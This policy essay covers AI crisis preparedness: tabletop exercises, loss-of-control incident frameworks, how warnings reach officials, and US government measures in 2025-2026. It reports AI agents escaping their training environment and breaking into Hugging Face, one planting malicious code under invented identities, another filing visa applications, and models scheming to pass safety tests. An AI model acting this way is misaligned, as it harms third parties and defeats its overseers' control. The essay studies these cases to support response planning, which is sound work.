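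*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer received government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government has some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

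The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They found that giving specific, practical information to the people most exposed was more useful than silence or a general warning.

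Officials in three European countries and players in Washington all wanted an independent way to check what a company told them. That agreement is stronger evidence than the result of any single run, but the exercises aren't fully independent of one another because RAND was involved in all of them and used the same method.

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry considered five possible futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI barely improves, and in the worst, people lose control of a superintelligent system. In two others, people can control superintelligence, but several rivals have it in one and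 a single power has it in the other. In the fifth, AI falls short of AGI and users can mostly control it, but society has come to depend on it too much.

Their main recommendation was to prepare for the whole range, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. A workshop like this is better suited to choosing warning targets than to finding out who would respond in a crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that nobody develop AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They caution that their report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views, so it would be wrong to cite this recommendation as the position of Canadian security officials.

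### What the exercises can establish

A single session can reveal a missing plan. If experienced officials can't work out how to shut down a fleet of hijacked robots, either no plan exists or the people who would need it don't know about it. Exercises are also a good way to bring out disagreements, such as the one over vigilantes, that might otherwise surface during a crisis.

Crisis exercises can't show how likely a crisis is. RAND wrote the robot attack into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control, so the rogue agents would appear in the second turn every time RAND ran it. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Players may still come away thinking a crisis is more likely than they did before, because imagining an event in detail tends to have that effect.

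The questions put to players also shape their answers. RAND asked players in the first turn of the Robot Insurgency to consider who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that attribution dominated the discussion. And because RAND writes both turns in advance, players never find out whether their first decisions would have worked. An exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 21 July 2026 partly avoided this problem. According to the think tank's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent could respond to what the players did, though Beijing might not respond in the same way.

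RAND's runs had no comparison group either. To create one, RAND could stage the same attack on Los Angeles but reveal in the second turn that a criminal gang had carried it out. If players still asked for backup power and secure telephones, these would be needed in any large cyberattack, and only the requests they no longer made would be specific to AI. RAND plans a related test in which some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. The results should give some idea of which capabilities would change players' decisions.

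Smith and colleagues report no survey of players' views before the exercise or months after it, so we can't tell whether it changed those views for long. RAND could question officials before an exercise and six months later, and compare their answers with those of officials who had only read a briefing on the same subject. It could also check whether any of the missing playbooks had been written by then, which matters more than whether the players liked the exercise.

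### From findings to a response plan

*Planning and Preparedness* concludes from across RAND's research on advanced AI that governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, found that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk and that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Somani and colleagues want companies to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

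Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) provides a scale that could help set thresholds. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to end. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Apollo divides deviations from the two more serious categories at the level of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national-level events. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count as a deviation, so a minister who used this scale would be less likely to raise a false alarm over it. But economic damage is a poor trigger, because nobody can add it up in the first hour.

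Most of the playbook is about limiting what an AI system could do if it went wrong. Apollo concentrates on this because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to maintain its software. Apollo would have it look at three things:

- The *deployment context* is where and for what the company uses the agent. A water supply is critical infrastructure, so the company should treat any failure as potentially serious and check whether it could spread to other systems.
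- *Affordances* are the means the agent has of affecting the world. If it can reach the controls of the pumps, the company should ask whether it needs to.
- *Permissions* are what the company authorises the agent to do with those means. It might let the agent read the pump settings but not change them.

These limits would help whether the agent was faulty, hijacked or hostile. Apollo also counts AI research as a high-stakes setting, alongside the military and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents were in such a setting in July 2026, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

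*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how to respond once control of an AI system is lost. After detecting and verifying an incident, responders contain it by cutting the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. They then have to neutralise the threat before lifting these measures and moving on to recovery, because the system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

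Gruetzemacher recommends different measures for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately work against people. An accident calls for *circuit-breakers*, which people install in advance, which act automatically and which they can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, so officials have to authorise each step up and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes of severity:

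| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, and points where a person must approve the next action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, and the use of other AI systems against the threat |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, and emergency controls on computing | Shutting down or splitting up networks, denying computing power, and a coordinated international response |
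| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries at once, and separation of infrastructure that crosses borders | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent human extinction or something close to it |

Officials have to know what kind of incident they face before they can choose a column, and RAND's players didn't know. The Hugging Face attack would have been hard to classify even weeks later. The agents began coordinating without being told to, which Gruetzemacher lists as a type of accident, but some of them also wrote that they knew the attack was out of bounds. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap. Officials could begin with the Class 0 measures from both columns, which demand fairly little, and put off the question of intent until they have to decide whether to go further.

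### Who decides, and on what evidence

Gruetzemacher's framework covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A plan for the incidents of 2026 has to start at a lower level of severity. The plan below is one possibility, and its deadlines are suggestions.

| Evidence | What people do | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets round a limit inside the company that runs it | Pause all runs with the same setup, save the logs and tell CAISI within a day | Nobody, since the pause is automatic. The engineer on call can't restart the runs alone | A separate team has tried to repeat the escape and failed |
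| An agent gets into someone else's computers | Stop the model throughout the company, cancel any passwords it may hold, and tell the victim and the government within an hour | The company's head of security or a named deputy | The victim finds no remaining access |
| The company can't stop the agent by normal means, or finds it running elsewhere | Have hosting companies isolate the machines, warn other governments and hold off retaliation until the source is clear | One federal official, named in advance | No known copy has run for 30 days |
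| Agents damage essential services in several places | Disconnect the most exposed systems, switch to backups and brief the public daily | The president, or a delegate if nobody can reach the White House | Operators have checked and reconnected the systems one at a time |

Staff can recognise all this evidence without knowing whose agent it is or what its goal is. The less disruptive steps also require less evidence, because taking them on a false alarm does less harm. Under this plan, the automatic pause would have begun when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during training in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI would also have had to do more than fix the flaws it already knew about before restarting its tests on 7 July.

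The automatic pause would often be unnecessary, and a company whose runs stopped every day would soon look for a way to switch it off. Limiting the pause to runs with the same setup would interrupt less work. The company could also count how often a pause uncovered a real problem and adjust the trigger every few months, as long as someone outside the team running the tests approved the change.

The third row is the hardest to carry out. An agent may copy itself within minutes, so the official has to be reachable at night and needs a deputy with the same powers. Hosting companies may refuse a request, so the plan should cite the law that lets the official order them to act. If no such law exists, Congress should pass one. The European exercises also suggest that the official shouldn't be responsible for promoting the AI industry, because the order may damage a company that the government has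 spent years supporting.

The official will then have to choose among the government's other tools. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides guiding questions for this choice, covering diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies. It deals mainly with malicious people who use AI in cyberattacks. Some of these tools, such as financial sanctions, have no obvious target when the threat is an AI agent that nobody sent.

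### Making a shutdown bearable

Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that could kill people. RAND's players wanted estimates of the side effects of their emergency measures but didn't have them. Gruetzemacher argues that stronger food and medicine supplies and more robust power systems would make leaders more willing to act, since a shutdown would then do less harm. For example, an official would have more freedom to order a shutdown if hospitals had fuel for a week rather than a day. Gruetzemacher also makes the much more speculative claim that such resilience could deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control.

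Two other RAND papers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also want leaders to assemble a trusted team of experts before a surprise, rehearse specific response plans, and choose the channels and spokespeople they will use to inform the public. Several Nordic countries have already sent citizens handbooks on what to do in a crisis. Langan Riekhof and Lin quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything" to make the point that people who have worked through a plan know what resources they have when events depart from it.

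They also suggested in May 2026 that agencies rehearse for the day when quantum computers break today's encryption. Governments had already adopted newer encryption standards to prepare for that day. Those standards were just as useful when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the older cryptography, which shows that a preparation can help whatever the cause of the crisis.

### Plans that governments already have

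China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper cites this as evidence that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. That may be right, and the listing gives officials a reason to monitor the danger. But listing an emergency doesn't establish who would switch off a runaway model, or when.

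*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. The detailed response frameworks that Gruetzemacher reviews all come from research organisations, including RAND, Apollo and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

If an agent escaped in the United States, the government would probably respond first under its procedures for cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating major cyber incidents and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the government's cyber-incident playbooks to account for AI. These documents are a reasonable basis for handling a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but neither named an official who could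 order a company to shut down its model.

Governments may have better plans that they keep secret. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of the power stations that most need disconnecting would be very useful to an attacker. But the engineer on call at an AI company still needs to know her part of the plan, and so does whoever answers when she calls the government at night.

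## Presenting the warning to security officials, and what they did

Governments plan for an AI emergency only if someone with authority thinks one could happen. Research on warnings of war suggests that when officials fail to act, the warnings themselves are often part of the reason. People who warn about AI often assume instead that officials have the evidence but lack the will to act on it.

### When officials heed a warning

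Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, noticed that after disasters such as the Rwandan genocide, the media often claimed that leaders had ignored excellent early warnings. He wondered whether the warnings had been that good. The university's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes the resulting study, which challenges the habit of blaming decision makers for a lack of political will.

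*When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), the last chapter of a book by Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most reports on politics in a foreign country were not presented as warnings, or the warning was heavily hedged or hidden among routine news. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) had already argued for a clearer distinction between actual warnings and mere signs and indications. A folder of AI incidents therefore becomes a warning only when someone draws a conclusion from it and tells a person who can act.

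The chapter names six factors that best explain whether a warning persuades:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake politically
- how able and credible the officials giving the warning are
- whether a few highly credible outsiders take up the cause
- what else is competing for attention
- which policies the recipients already favour

The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) adds a point missing from these six, whether the warner offers the recipient something to do. Its example is pandemics. Experts had warned of one for years without estimating how lethal or transmissible it would be or roughly when it would come, and they recommended little beyond taking the danger seriously.

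Based on this research, anyone preparing a warning about AI can check whether the recipient trusts the source, whether the claim is specific, whether the recipient could act on the warning, and whether it fits the recipient's existing goals. Fit with those goals probably matters more for AI than it did for foreign wars, because acting on a warning about AI may require a government to interfere with an industry it wants to succeed.

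### Four warnings about AI

The table applies these checks to four public attempts to warn American officials. The entries on fit are judgments.

| Warning | Source | Claim | Requested action | Fit with officials' agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre, March 2025 | A RAND vice president | AGI is plausible and could cause five kinds of security problem | Use the five problems to evaluate the next National Defense Strategy | Good on China and cyberattacks, poor on loss of control |
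| Chorev and Predd, July 2025 | Two RAND researchers | AI could force a crisis on leaders within the decade | Prepare for hard trade-offs and be ready to change plans | Good, since it doesn't require a firm view about AI |
| CNAS, July 2026 | A security think tank | AI agents have already hacked a company without orders, and worse failures may follow | Four groups of measures, several addressed to named agencies | Good on funding and sharing information, poor on overseeing companies' internal models |
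| Easterly in the Oman Observer, August 2026 | A former head of the US cyberdefence agency | The summer's incidents may be early signs of something much worse | A weekly council that reports to one White House official | Mixed, since it needs no new law but does need the president's interest |

Mitre's testimony shows how a setting can shape a warning. The hearing was about how the Pentagon could use AI in cyber operations, and the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists only two senators as present. The chairman, Mike Rounds, opened with recent cyberattacks, China's DeepSeek and the need to get AI tools to the military quickly. The other two witnesses worked for companies that supply AI to governments, and the one from Scale AI complained that the Defense Department had not launched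 a new AI programme in nearly a decade.

In his written testimony, Mitre explained that an AGI might be misaligned and, in the extreme case, might resist being turned off. He left both points out of his spoken statement and said only that such a system could act beyond human control. Witnesses have to shorten their remarks, and the full text went into the record, but the points he cut were the ones furthest from the senators' interests. He also hedged in the way Meyer and his colleagues describe. Four of his five problems begin with what AGI "might" do, and the other with what the pursuit of AGI "could" do.

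Chorev and Predd chose past crises that national security leaders would recognise. They add that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will seem obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a leader identify those ideas in advance.

CNAS could be much more specific because it had a real incident to describe. Its article appeared six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Among other things, it asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance confirming that AI companies may work together on alignment without breaking antitrust law. An official could start drafting that the same week. Because CNAS wrote so soon, it had to rely on OpenAI's first account, in which the models were only trying to cheat on a test. METR complicated that account a month later, but relying on it did little harm because none of CNAS's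 four groups of measures depended on it.

Of these sources, Easterly is the most obviously credible to a security audience because she has worked in both counterterrorism and cyberdefence. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, she describes an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. She also made the most detailed request.

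### The weekly council

Easterly wants the government to convene a weekly AI risks council, where technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review recent incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of open-weight models and developers in China. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what they should do now if it were true.

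Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the main gaps in the council's knowledge, and steps to reduce the risks. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response, or raise the gravest risks with the president.

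She bases the idea on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials together while she ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. She calls it imperfect, but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government convenes them with a purpose. It lacked a regular schedule and someone with the power to act on what it found.

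Making one official accountable would fix one of the worst faults of 2001, when no one took charge of following up the Phoenix memo or the trail of Mihdhar and Hazmi. Listing the evidence against each scenario is also good practice, and few warnings include it.

The council would still depend on what the companies told it. If it had met in early June 2026, OpenAI's representative would probably not have mentioned the agents' messages to one another. Some OpenAI staff had seen the messages by then, but the company's leaders still did not understand what they meant in July. Easterly thinks the council needs no new statute, so disclosure would be voluntary, and a company could also keep quiet about an incident it did understand.

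She had been more sceptical of voluntary arrangements in early June. In *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (The New York Times, 2026), she wrote that a voluntary framework could not guarantee government experts a chance to evaluate the most important capabilities before release. She asked Congress to impose lasting obligations on the most advanced models. The two positions are compatible if the council is a stopgap that could start next week while Congress works on a law.

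The council's central question may also cause trouble, because people who meet every week to look for the most dangerous plausible explanation will find one each time. The assessment should also include the most mundane explanation and a probability for each, so that the White House official can later check how often the council was right. That official would also need the power to stop an agent already running on other people's computers, since ordering tests and convening a response would not stop it.

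### How security officials see AI

The most direct evidence on what security leaders think comes from *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI that draws on interviews with senior figures in national security. One interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard the arguments about AI but don't feel that they are true. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

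A briefing can fill a gap in information, but for a gap in belief, Pruet and colleagues suggest letting officials experiment and train with the technology themselves. If they are right, watching an agent break out of a sandbox might persuade officials more than another comparison with Pearl Harbor would.

The same paper also gives a reason why officials might believe the warning and still not act. If scientists can't say whether AI will soon undermine existing defences, expensive preparations look premature. Pruet and colleagues worry that this uncertainty has created "a period of false stability." They also point out that the argument over timing has narrowed to two years versus ten, and that security institutions change too slowly for either.

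These interviews are weaker evidence about serving officials than they first appear. The paper's acknowledgements list 18 people who spoke to OpenAI. Many are former officials and four work at national laboratories, but none is a serving official at the White House, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. One was OpenAI's chief economist. Two others were RAND's president and Richard Danzig, a RAND board member, so the sample includes people from an organisation that was already giving the warning.

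The interviewees reportedly worried about cyberattacks, biological threats, faster and cheaper wars, authoritarian surveillance and the removal of human judgment from important decisions. The summary of the interviews doesn't mention an AI agent that acts against its operators' wishes. But Pruet and colleagues published the summary in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and officials might answer differently now.

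Danzig's interview with ChinaTalk helps explain why security officials may not act on even a credible warning. Besides the habit of waiting for a dramatic future, he describes a defence establishment that puts daily readiness first, such as finding munitions to send to Ukraine. AI needs attention from month to month or year to year, and hardly anyone's job works on that schedule. He also thinks senior officials have far too little expertise in AI. A warning that AI may cause a crisis "this decade" is therefore likely to reach someone who has more urgent work and lacks the knowledge to judge it.

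Neither the OpenAI interviews nor Danzig's account tests whether it helps to describe AI as a strategic surprise. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which 300 officials receive the same facts about the July break-in. A third would also read a comparison to 9/11, another third a comparison to a faulty aircraft, and the rest no comparison. Researchers would then ask each group which measures it would fund. If the 9/11 group wanted more money for spying on China and the aircraft group wanted better testing, the framing would have a large effect on officials' priorities, but not the effect its supporters hope for.

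### What the government did, 2025 to 2026

The first main measure was a bill that Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced on 29 September 2025. Its stated purpose was to give Congress the test data it needs to oversee AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. PYMNTS noted that the bill conflicted with White House policy on AI.

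The senators acted before any publicly known case of an AI agent escaping and hacking another company. They counted weaponisation by foreign adversaries and harm to labour markets as adverse incidents, along with loss of control and "scheming behavior", which are terms from AI safety research. Their bill does not mention surprise attacks or early warning.

On 31 July 2025, four months after he chaired Mitre's hearing, Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Congress included a revised version in the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) puts the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer in charge of the committee, which must meet at least every three months and report by 31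 January 2027.

Rounds's bill was mostly about adopting AGI and countering rivals who might use it, and it mentioned ethical guardrails only briefly. The final text added governance, risk mitigation, and an assessment of whether people could override AI in military operations. It also dropped the bill's definition of AGI, so the law doesn't define what the committee has to plan for.

The text gives no reason for the committee, though DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that lawmakers drafted it with America's adversaries in mind. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the whole act, many meant to speed up adoption. Outside groups also had some influence. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI claims credit for helping a neighbouring section on assessing AI models survive the final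 negotiations.

The Pentagon had orders from Congress to study human control of advanced AI and orders from Secretary Pete Hegseth to move faster. On 12 January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force", which GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes as an effort to accelerate AI and dismantle barriers to it. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he set up a team that could waive any requirement not written into law, and named test and evaluation among the areas where it would remove barriers.

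Two disclosures by Anthropic, which Nguyen calls bolts of lightning in *Scaling Intelligence*, then changed the discussion about cybersecurity. In November 2025, the company revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. In April 2026, it announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos.

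On 4 May, Dean Ball and his co-author, former AI advisers to presidents of different parties, complained in The New York Times that "Washington lacks urgency." Their article, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), called the risks immediate. Later that month, President Trump was due to sign an order asking companies to send new models to the government before release. He dropped it a few hours before the ceremony because he worried that it would hamstring the private sector. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, a similar order with a shorter review before release.

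Besides the voluntary review, the order creates a clearinghouse where the government and companies can work together to find and fix software flaws, and it promises support for rural hospitals, community banks and small utilities. Easterly described the order as an attempt to get ahead of people who might exploit AI's hacking abilities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* treats it as a first step toward better cyberdefence.

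Two weeks later, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a plan much closer to the warning method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. Its staff would define tiers of AGI to guide intelligence collection, run tabletop exercises, write response plans with AI developers and data-centre operators, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. They would also assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself.

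The first reactions to the July break-in were muted. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) observed on 7 August that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." An article posted the day before by the Office of Rep. Lieu had called for a kill switch and pointed out that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their letter was about attackers who use AI tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), whereas OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without an order from anyone.

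In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and six of them later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on control incidents the same month.

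### What moved the government

Someone warned about AI in almost every month of these two years, so some warning came before every measure. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a warning worked. A better test is whether the measure's details match the warning that supposedly caused it.

By that standard, demonstrated cyber capability explains Executive Order 14409 best. Trump signed the order about two months after the Mythos announcement, and it defines the models it covers by how well they hack. The July break-in can't have contributed, because it came after the order. Chinese hackers' use of Claude probably contributed, but the order came seven months after that use was disclosed. The number of flaws Mythos found seems to have been the deciding factor, perhaps because the flaws put every company and agency at risk at once.

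Politics explains the order's final form. Nothing important about AI changed between the abandoned signing in May and the successful one in June, but the order's burden on companies was reduced after the president objected to it.

Incidents best explain what happened in October. The demand for immediate disclosure directly followed the visa case, and the guidance on control incidents covers the sort of behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting. The September accord is harder to explain. It followed both the break-in and the companies' letter about cyberattacks, and companies may prefer a voluntary accord to the laws that Congress was considering. Its reliance on safety auditors fits concern about incidents somewhat better than concern about foreign hackers.

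Section 1535 is the main evidence that the warning persuaded officials. Senator Rounds heard Mitre, a RAND expert, explain why the security community should plan for AGI, then proposed a committee to do that. But Rounds had opened the hearing by talking about China and faster adoption of AI, and his bill resembles those remarks more than Mitre's warning about artificial entities. Harrigan's amendment, with its exercises, plans and collection requirements, looks more like a product of the warning approach. RAND's exercises may have influenced it, but the text cites no sources.

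This record leaves out what officials told one another in private. Meyer and his colleagues found that warnings from outside a government influence those its own officials give. A classified NSA briefing on Mythos could have mattered more than all the articles combined, and its author might have read some of them. Warnings may also take effect later, when an incident makes someone want an earlier proposal. In July 2026, CNAS asked for more information about incidents inside companies, and the October guidance covered such incidents.

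Judging by the public evidence, cyber capability and incidents were the main reasons the government acted, and politics limited how much it did. The comparison with surprise attack may have helped some people understand these events, but no measure taken in this period clearly depended on it.

### Rivals, misuse and agents acting on their own

Most of these measures were designed mainly to deal with people who misuse AI or foreign governments that build it. The table compares how well each measure covers an AI agent that acts without instructions.

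| Measure | Misuse and foreign rivals | Agents acting without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Covered | Covered explicitly, if Congress passes it |
| Section 1535 | The main concern, along with adoption | Partly, through human override of the military's own systems |
| Executive Order 14409 | The main concern | Indirectly, since a model that hacks well is also better able to escape |
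| Harrigan's amendment | The main concern | Partly, through exercises and attention to autonomy and deception |
| September accord | Partly | Probably, depending on what the auditors examine |
| October guidance | Covered only where an agent also compromises its operator's controls | The main concern, but companies can ignore it |

Of the measures, a bill and a piece of voluntary guidance deal most clearly with agents acting on their own. Harrigan's amendment shows that even a serious effort can easily end up focused on rivals. It would set up a permanent team to follow China's progress, with a classified database of military AI programmes and the people who run them. It would not set up a similar team for agents inside American companies, although the only agents known to have broken into Hugging Face came from an American company.

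Better cyberdefence helps in both cases, because a bank that has repaired its software is harder to break into, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But a review before release would not have caught the research model behind most of the July break-in, since OpenAI had not released it. A defence designed to spot foreign hackers may also miss an agent using a valid password on its own company's network.

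To avoid choosing between these dangers, Nguyen proposes "an audit of assumptions" rather than louder alarms. He argues that for 30 years cybersecurity has assumed that sophisticated attacks are expensive, that every account belongs to a person, and that somebody will use their judgment before anything important happens. He illustrates the danger of relying on these assumptions with a case from Meta in March 2026, in which there was no attacker to detect. An AI agent posted incorrect advice on an internal forum without its operator's approval. An employee followed the advice, and sensitive data was exposed for nearly two hours.

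Nguyen proposes that the Office of the National Cyber Director be given six months to list the security assumptions behind federal civilian systems and critical infrastructure. The proposal does well on the four checks because it names an office, a product and a deadline, and it appeals both to officials who want to adopt AI quickly and to those who fear it. Even an official who doubts that AI will ever escape human control might want to know which power companies assume that everyone with a password is human. The list would be less useful for a danger that doesn't involve any of the assumptions on it.

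## False alarms, exaggerated threats and arms racing

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Bush administration cited such assessments before the invasion of March 2003, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, but searchers later found neither the stockpiles nor the nuclear programme. The reviews of Pearl Harbor and 9/11 mostly examine why officials missed a danger, so they offer little protection against believing and acting on a false warning, as happened with Iraq.

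### How analysts misread Iraq

The commission President Bush set up to investigate reported in March 2005 that analysts had skewed their work "by requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD" (reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005). Iraq had previously hidden weapons programmes from United Nations inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, this reinforced the presumption that it still had weapons, and analysts dismissed evidence that it did not. An analyst who assumes concealment can treat an empty warehouse as a sign that someone moved the weapons.

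The agencies also got much of their information about biological weapons from an unreliable defector. The estimate had many caveats, but the president and other officials left them out of their definitive public statements.

*Travails of Intelligence Assessment* contrasts the failure of imagination before 9/11 with a "fertile imagination" about Iraq. That is only half right, because analysts also failed to consider seriously that Iraq might have got rid of its weapons while still acting as if it had something to hide. Listing that explanation beside the others, as in analysis of competing hypotheses, might have helped. It might not have prevented the war, though, since the article says several senior officials had already made up their minds.

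People who test AI models could make the same mistake. A model may recognise that it is being tested, so a clean result is only weak evidence that it is safe. But an analyst who already believes the model is scheming may even treat a clean result as proof that it hides its scheming well.

But if a failed test would raise her estimate, a clean one must lower it, at least slightly. Suppose she starts with a 30 percent estimate that the model is scheming, and thinks a scheming model would fail 20 percent of tests and an honest one 2 percent. A failed test should raise her estimate to 81 percent, and a clean one lower it to 26 percent. If her estimate rises whatever the result, she isn't learning from the tests.

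### What would lower the alarm

People can cite "failure of imagination" to justify almost any warning. Nobody can prove that an imagined disaster won't happen, and the person giving the warning can accuse doubters of lacking imagination.

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, makes a similar complaint about AGI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He points to a book by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors in which AI brings both order and chaos, and leaves leaders both better informed and unable to trust their intelligence. He compares this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI could strengthen one government and weaken another without contradiction. But a warning that fits every outcome is useless to officials because they can't tell what would count against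 it.

A warning staff can avoid this by writing down how probable it thinks the event is, what evidence would lower that estimate, and when it will review the warning. On 1 January, for example, it might estimate a 10 percent chance that, before 1 July, an AI agent will run for more than a day on computers its developer can't control. It would lower the estimate to 3 percent if outside testers tried to produce such an escape at the six largest AI companies and failed every time. On 1 July, it would either withdraw the warning or renew it with a new estimate.

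Stating a probability makes it harder to pass off a vivid scenario as a likely one. One half-year without the predicted event would not refute a 10 percent forecast. But if the staff made 50 independent forecasts at 10 percent and none came true, they would almost certainly be exaggerating the risk, because sound forecasts would produce that result only about once in 200 times.

Agreeing in advance on what evidence would lower the alarm might have mattered most for Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the invasion without finding stockpiles. If the agencies had written in October that such a result would reduce their confidence, they would have had to revise the estimate before the war began.

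None of this is a reason to imagine fewer dangers. The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how officials respond. The same mistaken estimate would have done far less damage if they had used it only to demand more inspections. Most alarms about rare dangers are false even when the indicators are good, so the first response to an AI warning should usually be reversible.

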